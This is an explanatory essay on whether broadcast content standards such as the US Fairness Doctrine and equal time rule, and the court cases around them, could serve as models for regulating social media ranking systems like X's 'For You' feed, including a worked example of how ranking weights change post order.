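# Lessons from broadcast public-interest standards for governing AI content ranking

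## Background: broadcast standards and ranking systems

A broadcast content standard is a rule about what radio and television stations must or must not air. Some standards forbid material, such as indecent language at hours when children are likely to be listening. Others require stations to cover public questions, present more than one side of them, or report the news without favouring a party. Governments have imposed such requirements for about a century. Nothing quite like them has governed the software that now selects what people see in social feeds, search results and lists of recommended videos, though lawmakers and scholars keep proposing similar rules.

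Broadcast standards apply to licensees, which are companies with government permission to broadcast on a given frequency or channel. A regulator grants the licenses and enforces the standards. The regulator in the United States has been the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) since 1934, and in Britain it is now the Office of Communications (Ofcom).

Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so a government that wants radio to work has to license one applicant and turn away the rest. *Talking Back* (Polansky, 1983), a handbook for campaigners who wanted airtime, describes the resulting bargain in American law. The public owns the airwaves, and a company gets a protected monopoly on part of them for a fixed term. In return, it must act as a trustee for its listeners.

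### One side of a ballot measure

Between mid-March and mid-May 1980, KKHI, an AM radio station in San Francisco, ran 135 paid advertisements for Proposition 10, a California ballot measure that would have overturned local rent control laws. The station had apparently aired nothing on the other side. The campaign against the measure complained under the Fairness Doctrine, the FCC policy that then required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity to be heard.

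*Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) uses the letters to trace what happened next. On 9 May the FCC gave KKHI four days to answer. The station replied that it had offered opponents of the measure one free spot for every five paid ones, but that they had never sent a tape. On 23 May the FCC wrote back that this was not enough. The offer did not make clear whether the 135 advertisements already aired would count, and the lack of a tape was no excuse because the station had a duty to seek out opposing views. Five days later KKHI reported that it had given the opponents 42 free spots and planned to air a local minister's statement against the measure 18 times. This satisfied both the complainant and the FCC.

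The standard did not stop anyone from buying advertisements, the FCC did not write any of what was broadcast, and the station did not have to give equal time. Over the whole run, the ratio was 135 spots to 42, or about 3.2 to 1. Rowan puts it at almost 1.4 to 1 over the last month of the campaign. Both figures are accurate for the same station, so the balance depends on the period counted.

The same campaign complained about a television station, KXTV, which had counted 15-second summaries of the case against Proposition 10, written and read by its own staff, toward its total of opposing material. The campaigners objected that the summaries were nearly useless and were not what they would have said. The FCC declined to judge the summaries' quality, counted the seconds and rejected the complaint. The Fairness Doctrine was therefore a contestable standard, meaning that reasonable people disputed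 what it required and an affected party could press its reading through a set procedure.

### The dates

American broadcast standards began with the Radio Act of 1927, which directed a new Federal Radio Commission to regulate the airwaves in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, point out that the Act also forbade the commission to censor, and that the two instructions were always in tension. The Act included the first version of the equal time rule, which required a station that gave or sold time to one election candidate to offer the same opportunity to the others.

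Some legislators wanted the Act to cover every political question. Polansky quotes Senator Howell of Nebraska, who thought it dangerous to let a few interests "determine what the public shall and shall not hear". The Act as passed covered only candidates.

The FCC replaced the Federal Radio Commission in 1934 and issued its general statement on fairness in a 1949 report. The report gave licensees a "dual obligation", in the words of a chronology in the archive file *Fairness Doctrine, 1971-1974*, to seek out issues of public importance and to present contrasting views on them. The FCC dropped the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, but the equal time rule for candidates survived. Britain, by contrast, still requires due impartiality under its Communications Act 2003, which Ofcom enforces. News and programmes on political controversy must not favour one side.

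### How a ranking system works

A ranking system is software that scores candidate items for a user and puts them in order. Most companies keep the details private, but X, formerly Twitter, is a partial exception. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that in August 2026 X published the code behind its "For You" feed, including the part that filters out problematic content. X had already outlined the design, in which the system retrieves posts, ranks them by a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and filters them. Most of the numbers below come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces one request through the August code. The process has four steps.

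1. Gather candidate items. For one refresh of the feed, the software collects a few thousand posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, because a model judged them promising for this user. A post that misses the pool cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

2. Predict the user's responses. For each post a model estimates about sixty separate quantities. Most are probabilities: the chance that this particular person will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. A few are amounts, such as how many seconds the person will spend looking.

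3. Combine the predictions into a score. The software multiplies each prediction by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. Some adjustments follow. X multiplies the score of a stranger's post by 0.75, for example, and when one author has several posts in the running, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%.

4. Order and filter. The software selects 50 posts, checks them against rules on what it may show, and displays 35. The rules are looser for accounts the user follows, with 26 fewer checks. One filter exists because of Brazilian electoral law and takes certain posts out of recommendations for the country's 2026 elections, so legislation already reaches into this step.

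People give more attention to the top of a feed than to the bottom. An item's exposure is the attention it is likely to get, given its position in the feed and the number of people who receive it.

### Why the weights are value choices

Suppose the pool has shrunk to three posts: a friend's holiday photo, an angry attack on landlords, and a newspaper's plain explanation of a rent control measure on the ballot. To keep the sum short, the score uses only three of the sixty predictions:

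score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reply weight × chance of a reply) + (copy weight × chance of copying the link)

The probabilities in the table are invented. The weights in the first score column (0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link) come from X's August code.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score at 0.5 / 5 / 20 | Score at 0.5 / 1 / 20 | Score at 1 / 1 / 1 |
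|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.270 | 0.190 | **0.321** |
| Angry attack | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.002 | **0.465** | 0.145 | 0.132 |
| Ballot explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.400 | **0.360** | 0.125 |

Under X's weights, the attack post scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.025 + 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.465 and ranks first. If the reply weight drops from 5 to 1, the explainer ranks first and the attack last. If all three weights are 1, the photo ranks first. The user and the predictions are the same in all three cases, so only the weights change the ranking.

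Small policy changes have the same effect. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts between people who follow each other. The bonus raises the reply weight on such posts from 5 to 20. If the holiday photo comes from a mutual follower, its score rises from 0.27 to 0.57, which moves it from last place to first. Negative weights lower a post's score. A report carried a weight of −234 in August, so if the model predicted even a one in a thousand chance that this user would report the attack, and no chance for the other two posts, the attack would lose 0.234 and drop to last place.

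JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of actual likes or reports, so one report does not cancel 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). The report weight is also large because people report posts far less often than they like them. The predicted probability of a report is therefore tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any effect.

Each weight in a ranking score does not necessarily reflect what the company values, but the score still isn't neutral. Equal weights are also a choice, and they favour whatever people do most casually. A company could instead tune the weights by experiment to increase the time users spend in the app, but choosing that goal is a value judgment.

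Platforms also adjust their ranking weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in discussing Twitter's 2023 code release. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each new release, reports that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December, with four changes along the way.

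Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. The study compared each person's answers to a standard survey of 19 basic values with the posts in two of their feeds, one made up of accounts they follow and one selected by X's software. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the selected feed than posts in line with them. A proposed explanation is that people engage more with posts they disagree with, and the ranking score treats that engagement as a sign of what they want to see. The values were self-reported and the study covered only X, so the size of the effect on other platforms is unknown.

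*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested ranking by values instead of engagement. Participants configured feeds around values they picked, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This difference doesn't show that the new order benefits anyone. Epstein, the first author of the study of 715 users, acknowledges that re-ranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes.

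Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished between what draws engagement and what an ideal feed should put first. They judged a feed as a whole, considering the diversity and balance of its perspectives. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the pool. A later adjustment reduces the number of near-duplicates, but this does not necessarily balance the sides represented in the feed.

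### The question and the parts of a regime

Rowan quotes the journalist Walter Lippmann on the press's power to settle each day "what shall seem important and what shall be neglected". Broadcast schedules and ranking systems both have this power over large audiences, although a schedule is the same for everyone and a feed differs from user to user. This raises the question of whether the methods that held broadcasters to public values can also work on ranking.

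*Back from the dead (again)* (Napoli, 2021) uses the history of the Fairness Doctrine to examine current proposals to put similar principles into social media regulation. Samples and Matzko see the same history as a warning because, in their view, a public interest test inevitably gives officials leverage over political speech. It is hard to weigh these positions while treating the Fairness Doctrine or public interest regulation as a single thing to revive or reject. A regime of this kind has six parts, and one may carry over to ranking where another fails.

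| Part | What it settles | KKHI, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Who may make rules for whom, and on what ground | The FCC licensed the station to use a public frequency |
| Written standard | What the company must do | Give contrasting views a reasonable opportunity |
| Detection | How anyone learns of a breach | Opponents tracked who was buying airtime and complained |
| Judgment | Who decides, and on what evidence | FCC staff, from the letters of both sides |
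| Sanction | What a breach costs | A demand to say how the station would comply, with the licence in the background |
| Review | Who can overturn the decision | The full commission, then the federal courts |

At first sight, the analogy looks weakest on legal power. Under the scarcity rationale, government may regulate broadcast content because there are fewer frequencies than people who want them. Samples and Matzko note that this rationale does not seem especially apt for the internet, where speakers don't each need a slice of spectrum. X also holds no licence that a regulator could decline to renew.

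Detection is a more practical problem, because outsiders can check a broadcast more easily than a ranking. The campaigners of 1980 could call a station's sales department and ask who had bought airtime, and anyone with a radio could hear the result. An outsider who wants to check a ranking needs the weights, the predictions and some record of what users saw. X took the unusual step of publishing its code, but Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* found that information about the training data was missing.

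Sanctions can influence broadcasters even when no one imposes them. In May 1979, voters in Dade County, Florida, decided on an ordinance to regulate smoking in enclosed public places. The tobacco industry's campaign bought time on at least sixteen stations, and a local group with a budget of $8,000 asked those stations for free time to reply. According to Polansky, all but one agreed to air one reply for every four paid spots. The group's lawyers filed a complaint with the FCC against the remaining station, which promised new prime-time programming within 24 hours, without an FCC ruling. The ordinance lost by fewer than a thousand votes.

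## The legal power to set content standards

The licence was the legal ground for the FCC's power over the content of American broadcasts, and a station that ignored the FCC risked losing it. Ranking systems operate without a licence, so whether a government can set standards for them depends on how much of the FCC's power came from the licence and on what could replace it.

### The licence bargain

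Under the Radio Act of 1927, a broadcaster paid nothing for its protected frequency but had to renew its licence regularly. The term was three years in the 1960s and is eight now. The FCC could revoke a licence mid-term, but renewal let it routinely ask what a station had been airing. It also chose between rival applicants partly by comparing the programmes they proposed.

Established stations had reasons to like this arrangement. *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) summarises the economist Thomas Hazlett's account, in which the leading broadcasters accepted public interest duties in exchange for barriers against new competitors, and Congress gained some authority over a powerful new medium. If Hazlett is right, protection from competitors helped make the duties acceptable to broadcasters. No agency protects social media companies in this way, so a government that wants to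 impose duties on them has less to offer and less to take away.

### *Red Lion* and the rights of listeners

The leading case on the FCC's power began at WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station. On 27 November 1964 it aired a 15-minute talk by the Reverend Billy James Hargis attacking Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican politician Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges, and that Cook had then worked for a publication with communist ties. Cook asked for free time to reply. His request turned out to be part of a wider Democratic campaign against right-wing radio. The station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook the time whether or not he would pay.

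While the station was appealing, the FCC wrote the duty into general rules. A station that aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a controversial issue had a week to notify that person, supply a script or tape and offer a chance to respond. A station that endorsed a candidate had 24 hours to make a similar offer to the candidate's opponents. An association of news directors challenged the rules and won in a lower court.

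In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court decided both disputes in the FCC's favour, without dissent. The court reasoned that if 100 people want to broadcast and there are only 10 frequencies, 90 of them must stay off the air whatever the law says. Nobody can therefore have a constitutional right to a licence, and the ten who get one have no better claim to speak than the other ninety. The government could have divided each frequency among many speakers, giving each a few hours a week. Making a station share a little of its time with the people it attacks is a milder form of that division. The court also ranked "the right of the viewers and listeners" above the broadcasters' own free speech rights.

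The broadcasters replied that stations would avoid controversy altogether if they had to give away airtime after every attack. The court called this chilling effect "at best speculative", because the networks said they would go on covering controversial issues and the FCC could insist that they did. It added that it could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the volume and quality of coverage.

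The Supreme Court did not explicitly uphold the Fairness Doctrine as a whole in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, according to the case's entry in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, though the justices assumed in a 1984 case that it had. *Red Lion* is often cited as upholding the doctrine.

### A right of reply in newspapers

In 1972 Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' organisation in Dade County, Florida, ran for the state legislature. The Miami Herald printed two editorials attacking him. A 1913 Florida law gave any candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply, as prominent as the attack and no longer. The Herald refused to print Tornillo's replies, which was a crime under that law.

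Tornillo's claim looks much like Cook's, but in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down. The justices first set out the case for access at length: chains had bought up newspapers, only 4% of large cities still had effective competition between papers, and starting a new one had become almost impossible. They did not dispute any of this. But they reasoned that an enforceable right of reply requires the government to compel editors to print material, and that the choice of what goes into a newspaper, "whether fair or unfair", belongs to the editors.

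The court added that editors who had to print replies might avoid controversy, the same chilling effect it had dismissed as speculative for broadcasters five years earlier. It never cited *Red Lion* or explained why the two cases came out differently. It came closest when it remarked that newspapers do not face a broadcaster's fixed limit of time, but it immediately noted that no newspaper can add pages forever.

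The physical shortage of frequencies must therefore explain the whole difference between Red Lion and Tornillo. Concentrated ownership can't explain it, because Tornillo's lawyers argued that newspaper ownership was concentrated and lost. Ranking is also concentrated in a few companies, so anyone who wants to regulate it on that ground would be making the same argument that failed in Tornillo.

### Is scarcity a good reason?

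The economist Ronald Coase had attacked the scarcity rationale in 1959, ten years before *Red Lion*. As Moss and Fein present his argument, almost every resource is scarce. A field can't be a wheat farm and a parking lot at once, but the government doesn't need to license farmers to prevent the conflict, because someone owns the field and whoever values it most can buy it. Congress could likewise have created property rights in frequencies and auctioned them. Scarcity shows only that there must be some way to choose who broadcasts, not that the government should choose, let alone attach conditions about content.

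Hazlett accepts Coase's economic argument but disagrees with his view that lawmakers in the 1920s had simply reasoned badly. In 1926, a court in the *Oak Leaves* case dealt with interference through property rights, ordering a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an established station's frequency. Congress passed the Radio Act within months. Hazlett concludes that lawmakers saw the market solution and rejected it because regulation served their interests.

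Moss and Fein judge the lawmakers more favorably. They read the debates as showing that members of Congress worried less about interference than about a few owners controlling the most powerful means yet invented of shaping opinion. Scarcity mattered because it made such control possible. Moss and Fein think a market would have been good enough if frequencies had been unlimited or if radio had had no political influence.

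This is a convincing account of why Congress acted, but it doesn't fully answer Coase. A cap on how many frequencies one owner could buy would have addressed the same fear without any rule about programmes. The reply also relies on the argument about concentrated power over opinion, which failed in *Tornillo*.

Some defences of content rules do not depend on scarcity. *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions*, a 2008 law review article by Magarian, collects several. One treats the licensee as a trustee, whose duties come with the licence however many frequencies exist. Another comes from the law professor Jerome Barron, who argued Tornillo's case before the Supreme Court. Barron held that private owners can suppress ideas as effectively as governments can, and that the First Amendment therefore supports public access to the media. The trust argument withstands Coase's objection but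 applies only to licence holders. Barron's argument would cover social media companies, but the court has not accepted it.

Lisa Zycherman argues for abandoning the broadcast exception altogether in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action*, published in October 2026. She says the conditions behind the ruling no longer exist because audiences are moving from broadcasting to streaming, yet the power it approved remains available to every president. In May 2026 the FCC restated the scarcity rationale in a notice to broadcasters. It said that if a station fails to serve the public interest, it could, among other measures, renew the licence with conditions or for a short term, demand an early renewal application, or send an application to a hearing. Zycherman wants Congress or the Supreme Court to hold content rules for broadcasting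 to the same First Amendment tests as rules for any other medium. *FCC Public Interest Power Is a Constitutional Relic* (Coats, 2026) reports that the Cato Institute's David Inserra made a similar argument in June.

The danger that officials will misuse the power is a stronger argument against *Red Lion* than the decline of scarcity. Two people still cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, and many Americans, especially poorer ones, still depend on broadcasting, as Zycherman acknowledges. Whether *Red Lion* stands hardly matters for ranking systems, because the Supreme Court has already declined to extend it to cable television and the internet. An American regulator therefore could not rely on it to regulate a feed.

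### *Moody v. NetChoice*

In 2021 Texas and Florida tried to regulate feeds without licensing the platforms. Texas forbade platforms with more than 50 million monthly users to remove, "de-boost" or deny equal visibility to posts because of their viewpoint. Florida's law, among other things, barred large platforms from demoting posts by or about election candidates. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block both laws. One appeals court held that the Florida law probably violated the First Amendment. Another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that moderating content is not speech.

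In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court set aside both judgments for a procedural reason and sent the cases back. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications. To win, it had to show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed the constitutional ones. Neither appeals court had worked out what else the laws covered, such as direct messages, email or customer reviews on a shopping site.

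The majority then gave the lower courts guidance in an opinion by Justice Kagan, which four other justices joined in full. It said that a company that selects and orders other people's speech is producing its own expression, as the editor of an opinion page or the organiser of a parade does. On the record so far, Facebook and YouTube do this when they apply their content standards to the News Feed and the homepage. It makes no difference that they accept most of what users post, or that nobody would mistake a user's opinion for the company's.

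The majority also rejected the purpose of the Texas law. The law's main sponsor had complained that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and Texas defended the law as a way to correct the mix of views. The court said that the government may not "un-bias" private speech. This aim failed even under intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient of the two usual tests, which requires a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression.

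A Fairness Doctrine for feeds would conflict with this reasoning because it would aim to improve the balance of views. Justice Alito, in a separate opinion, called the guidance nonbinding because the judgment didn't depend on it. But five justices had told the lower courts how they saw the question, and a state would be unwise to ignore them.

### Feeds that only follow the user

In a footnote, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose software responds "solely to how users act online", giving people what they seem to want without any independent content standards. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote that if people decide to exclude posts supporting a candidate and write software to find them, the software carries out their choice and the First Amendment protects it. She thought the answer might be different for software that shows each user more of whatever they engaged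 with before, or for a company that uses a large language model both to determine which posts are "hateful" and to remove them.

State courts have given this footnote a lot of weight. Fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024, alleging that its feed keeps children hooked, and TikTok answered that its recommendations are protected speech. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody* reports that at least ten of them have defeated the company's attempts to have the cases dismissed, though several courts relied on other grounds. A New York judge held that the complaint concerned "the editorial choices of the user" and not the company's. Zhao proposes asking whether a ranking system uses features of the videos themselves, such as their subject, or only the record of who watched and liked them. A system that uses only that record can't express its designers' opinions about content, because it has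 no information about content.

Zhao discusses some of the good objections to this test. The law professor Jack Balkin points out that people chose to maximise engagement, so the software still serves human goals. Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier think almost every feed probably has content standards, since every platform moderates. Zhao answers that removing posts and ranking them are separate functions, and that if "relevance" counts as a message, nearly any ordering would be protected. The courts have not settled this. Judges deciding a motion to dismiss treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true, so these rulings do not establish how TikTok's ranking works.

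X's feed is hard to classify. It ranks posts by predicted reactions, which resembles the software in the footnote, but people at X chose the weights and wrote the rules that filter posts out. A company that wanted constitutional protection could also add a few content preferences to its ranking and cite them in court.

California's SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent agrees. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit declined to block that part of the law because whether a feed is expressive depends on facts that NetChoice had not supplied. It did block a requirement to hide like counts from minors, which it treated as a restriction on content. NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025) accuses the judges of narrowing *Moody* without offering a workable replacement test. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief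 supporting the feed ruling's outcome, stresses in *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* that *Moody* never declared all algorithmic feeds expressive.

In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused several large companies an injunction against the same law. Masnick (2026) objects in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* that the ruling protects a decision to block a post but not a decision to recommend one. The Florida case is also still pending. Masnick (2026) reports in *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* that the trial judge again treated moderation as protected but declined to rule for either side without a trial.

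Apart from Florida's, these disputes are about addiction and children, and none tests a duty to balance viewpoints. If a feed is not the company's speech, the closest precedent may be a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court let California make a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets, because the owner was not expressing anything. That would help a state that wanted to require companies to carry posts. But a company can't balance a feed without sorting posts by viewpoint, and a feed sorted that way no longer fits the footnote.

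### Pluralism as the legal ground in Europe

European governments have a more direct legal basis for setting content standards. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, but it allows legal restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for certain listed aims, and it expressly allows states to license broadcasters. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted the article as requiring states to secure pluralism, meaning a real range of independent voices and views. In *Informationsverein Lentia v. Austria* (1993), it called the state the ultimate guarantor of pluralism and found that a shortage of frequencies could no longer justify Austria's public broadcasting monopoly. Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in 1981, holding that private broadcasting needs legislation to protect the range of opinion even if the shortage ends.

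The power to enforce content standards can include revoking a broadcaster's licence. Moldova's regulator revoked the licence of the television channel NIT after repeatedly finding political bias in its news, and in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision. The judges still considered how few national frequencies Moldova had at the time, but as one factor among several, including the station's record and the lesser penalties the regulator had tried first.

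A European legislature can name pluralism as the purpose of a ranking law, as Germany has done, but an American legislature would need a different purpose. A court challenge to the European law would be about whether the duty it imposes is necessary and proportionate.

### Other levers

American proposals need a different basis, and the most common is company size. Florida's law covered companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. A size threshold limits who must comply but doesn't justify the rule, and in *Tornillo* the Supreme Court had already refused to treat a powerful newspaper differently. Thresholds are most useful for procedural duties such as publishing ranking criteria, explaining decisions or hearing appeals. Courts test such duties by whether the disclosure unduly burdens speech. The two appeals courts in *Moody* disagreed about whether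 explaining millions of decisions a day would do so, and the Supreme Court left the question to them.

Platforms' closest equivalent to a free broadcast licence is their protection from liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects them from most lawsuits over what their users post, and Congress could ask for something in return. A 2019 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have required large platforms to prove to the Federal Trade Commission that their moderation was politically neutral in order to keep that protection. This condition has the same aim as the Texas law and would probably face the same objection. Losing Section 230 protection would also be a weak threat, because nobody can sue a company merely for running a one-sided feed. Liability works better against concrete harms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective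 design, and in June, as Zhao recounts, the judge rejected their Section 230 defence because the verdict was based on design, not content.

As a justification for regulation, market power has the best record in court. Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and in 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the rule because its purpose was to keep local broadcasting alive for households without cable. The majority in *Moody* distinguished that case from Texas's on this point, and wrote that where the government's interest is not in altering speech, the prospects for regulation are "entirely different". EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* takes this as a sign that states can regulate even protected curation if their purpose is valid. Competition law could support breaking up a company or requiring it to open its service to rival ranking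 systems. It might also support a requirement to carry local news if evidence showed an economic threat to local newsrooms.

In May 2025, Missouri's attorney general announced a rule that would make platforms let users choose outside moderators. Masnick (2025), in *Missouri AG Thinks Supreme Court Ruling Lets Him Control Social Media Moderation*, argues that the rule contradicts the Supreme Court ruling the attorney general bases it on. The rule is easier to defend than the Texas law because it would not impose a particular mix of views, but it would still override the company's own selection of content.

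Governments can also set terms for what they buy. A July 2025 executive order directed US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Governments could set similar terms for a search tool for public schools or a recommendation system for a public broadcaster's app. Such terms can affect commercial feeds only indirectly, because the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds.

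## How the US Fairness Doctrine worked

The FCC could legally end a station's licence over what it aired, but in practice the Fairness Doctrine required fairly little of stations, and the FCC seldom enforced even that.

### The two duties

A station had to devote a reasonable share of its time to public issues. When it covered a controversial issue of public importance, it also had to look for people with contrasting views. If they could not pay for time, the station had to air their side free. Lawyers called this obligation the Cullman principle, after a 1963 FCC ruling on Cullman Broadcasting.

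The station still made most of the choices, including which issues to cover, who would speak for the other side and in what kind of programme. It did not have to balance any single programme, because the FCC looked at everything the station had aired on the issue. Rowan suggests that people would have understood the policy better under the name "Overall Balanced Programming Doctrine". The two sides did not need equal time either. In 1980 KGO-TV in San Francisco satisfied the doctrine by running one free spot for a proposed surtax on oil company profits for every 5.4 paid advertisements against it.

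### Equal time, personal attacks and editorials

The public often confused the Fairness Doctrine with three related rules that gave particular people a claim to airtime. In October 1982, for example, the Washington Post reported that Democrats wanted time under the Fairness Doctrine for each of their congressional candidates to answer a speech by President Reagan. The doctrine entitled them only to have someone present a contrasting view on air.

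| Rule | What triggered it | What the station owed | Who could speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Doctrine | Coverage of a controversial public issue | A reasonable opportunity for contrasting views, across all its programmes | Anyone the station chose |
| Equal time rule | A candidate's appearance, paid or free, outside news programmes | The same opportunity on the same terms, with an audience of similar size | The candidate's opponents |
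| Personal attack rule | An attack on the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group, during discussion of a controversial issue | Notice, a script, tape or summary, and an offer of time to reply | The person or group attacked |
| Political editorial rule | The station's own editorial for or against a candidate | Notice and an offer of time before the election | Candidates the station had opposed or passed over |

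The strictest rule was the equal time rule, Section 315 of the Communications Act. If a station sold one candidate five minutes in prime time, it had to sell an opponent five minutes in prime time too. It could not edit what candidates said in their own airtime. Before the 1984 election, Hustler publisher Larry Flynt said he would run for president and threatened to put X-rated clips in his commercials. Broadcasters were unsure whether the ban on censoring candidates outweighed the ban on obscenity.

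The personal attack rule did not cover newscasts, attacks on candidates or attacks on foreign public figures. The FCC put the rule in writing to make this part of the doctrine "more precise and more readily enforceable", according to the Supreme Court in *Red Lion*. Rowan finds that the FCC never defined an attack precisely and that some of its rulings look inconsistent as a result.

### How the FCC arrived at the standard

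The FCC's policy was much harsher at first. In 1941 Mayflower Broadcasting applied for a frequency that the station WAAB was already using. WAAB had broadcast editorials that supported political candidates or took positions on public issues. The FCC rejected Mayflower's application on other grounds, but it declared that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate" and renewed WAAB's licence only after the station promised to stop broadcasting editorials.

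The industry attacked this ban on editorials as a violation of free speech. Pickard (2018), in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*, finds that most progressives of the time preferred keeping the ban to a duty to air every side. They considered the ban a firmer limit on the political power of commercial stations, and the great majority of listeners who wrote to the FCC also supported it. Pickard describes the Fairness Doctrine as a kind of consolation prize for the reformers.

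The FCC held eight days of hearings in March and April 1948. Its June 1949 report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, allowed stations to editorialise if they also gave listeners a chance to hear opposing positions. Two commissioners took no part and one dissented. Another, Commissioner Webster, warned that the report might leave a licensee in a "state of confusion" because it gave stations wide discretion without making clear how the FCC would judge their use of it.

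Congress became involved in 1959, after the FCC ruled that a Chicago television station owed equal time to Lar Daly, a perennial candidate who was running for mayor. The station had shown a news item about the incumbent, Richard Daley, greeting the president of Argentina. Members of Congress realised that stations might stop covering campaigns, including their own. They quickly exempted newscasts, news interviews, live coverage of events and most news documentaries from the equal time rule.

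Congress then added a sentence saying that the news exemption did not relieve stations of their obligation "to afford reasonable opportunity for the discussion of conflicting views". The sentence has two plausible readings. Congress may have made the Fairness Doctrine a statutory duty, which the FCC could not drop without congressional consent. Or Congress may only have made clear that the exemption left existing FCC policy unchanged, in which case the FCC could still change that policy. A congressional report called the sentence a "restatement of the basic policy", which fits either reading.

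Friendly's *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975) lists the doctrine as "codified in law, 1959". Rowan agrees, though he concedes that Congress hardly debated it. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) called the question of codification "more problematic". By then the commission had concluded that the doctrine harmed the public interest, so it had a reason to prefer the view that the doctrine had not been codified, but it left the matter to Congress.

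### What a complainant had to prove

The FCC did not monitor stations for fairness. It waited for complaints, and it required each complainant to supply seven facts:

1. the name of the station or network;
2. the controversial issue on which it had aired a view;
3. the date and time of the broadcast;
4. the reasons for thinking the issue controversial and of public importance;
5. an accurate summary of the view or views aired;
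6. the reasons for believing that the station had not aired contrasting views anywhere in its overall programming;
7. whether the station had given the other side an opportunity, or said that it would.

The hardest part of a Fairness Doctrine complaint was proving that a station had never aired the other side. In 1973 the Wilderness Society complained that ABC had run commercials for a method of cutting timber and given its opponents no time. The FCC dismissed the complaint for lack of proof and added that ABC did not have to tell the society what it had aired. Stations had to open their programme logs to the public after 45 days, but the logs lacked detail and were useful mainly for counting paid advertisements.

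In practice, a person filing a fairness complaint had to listen to the station for weeks. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, thought this requirement shut out ordinary citizens and did little to test complaints. A communications lawyer knew the formula and could recite that the client had followed the station's news for a certain time and never heard the opposing view.

Many people wrote to the FCC with a different complaint, that a news report was biased or false. The FCC acted on such letters only if the writer had outside evidence, such as an employee's testimony that managers had ordered the distortion. Martin Dann listed 35 errors in a 1978 ABC documentary that he considered propaganda for the Palestine Liberation Organization. ABC would not meet him, so he asked the FCC to make the network answer his questions. The FCC refused because helping him gather evidence would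 be doing indirectly what it had said it would not do directly.

### From letter to ruling

Rowan traced complaint letters through the FCC's offices in the early 1980s. Clerks logged each letter and sent it to the branch that handled fairness and political broadcasting, where an analyst or legal technician read it. About half were filed immediately as needing no response, including some that were copies of letters addressed to a station. About half of the remaining writers received a five-page form explaining what a complaint had to contain, and most of those who received it never wrote again.

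Letters that raised harder questions went to one of four staff lawyers, who usually replied that the complainant had not made an initial case. If the case was strong enough, the FCC asked the station to respond. The complainant could answer the response, the station could reply to that answer, and the staff then decided the case from the written submissions. The losing side could appeal to the full commission and then to the federal courts. Between 1979 and 1981 the commission decided 18 fairness appeals and upheld its staff in every one.

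Figures for the 1980 fiscal year show how few complaints got through:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Fairness matters that the public brought to the FCC | 10,301 |
| Cases in which the FCC asked the broadcaster to respond | 28 |
| Cases the FCC decided against the broadcaster | 6 |

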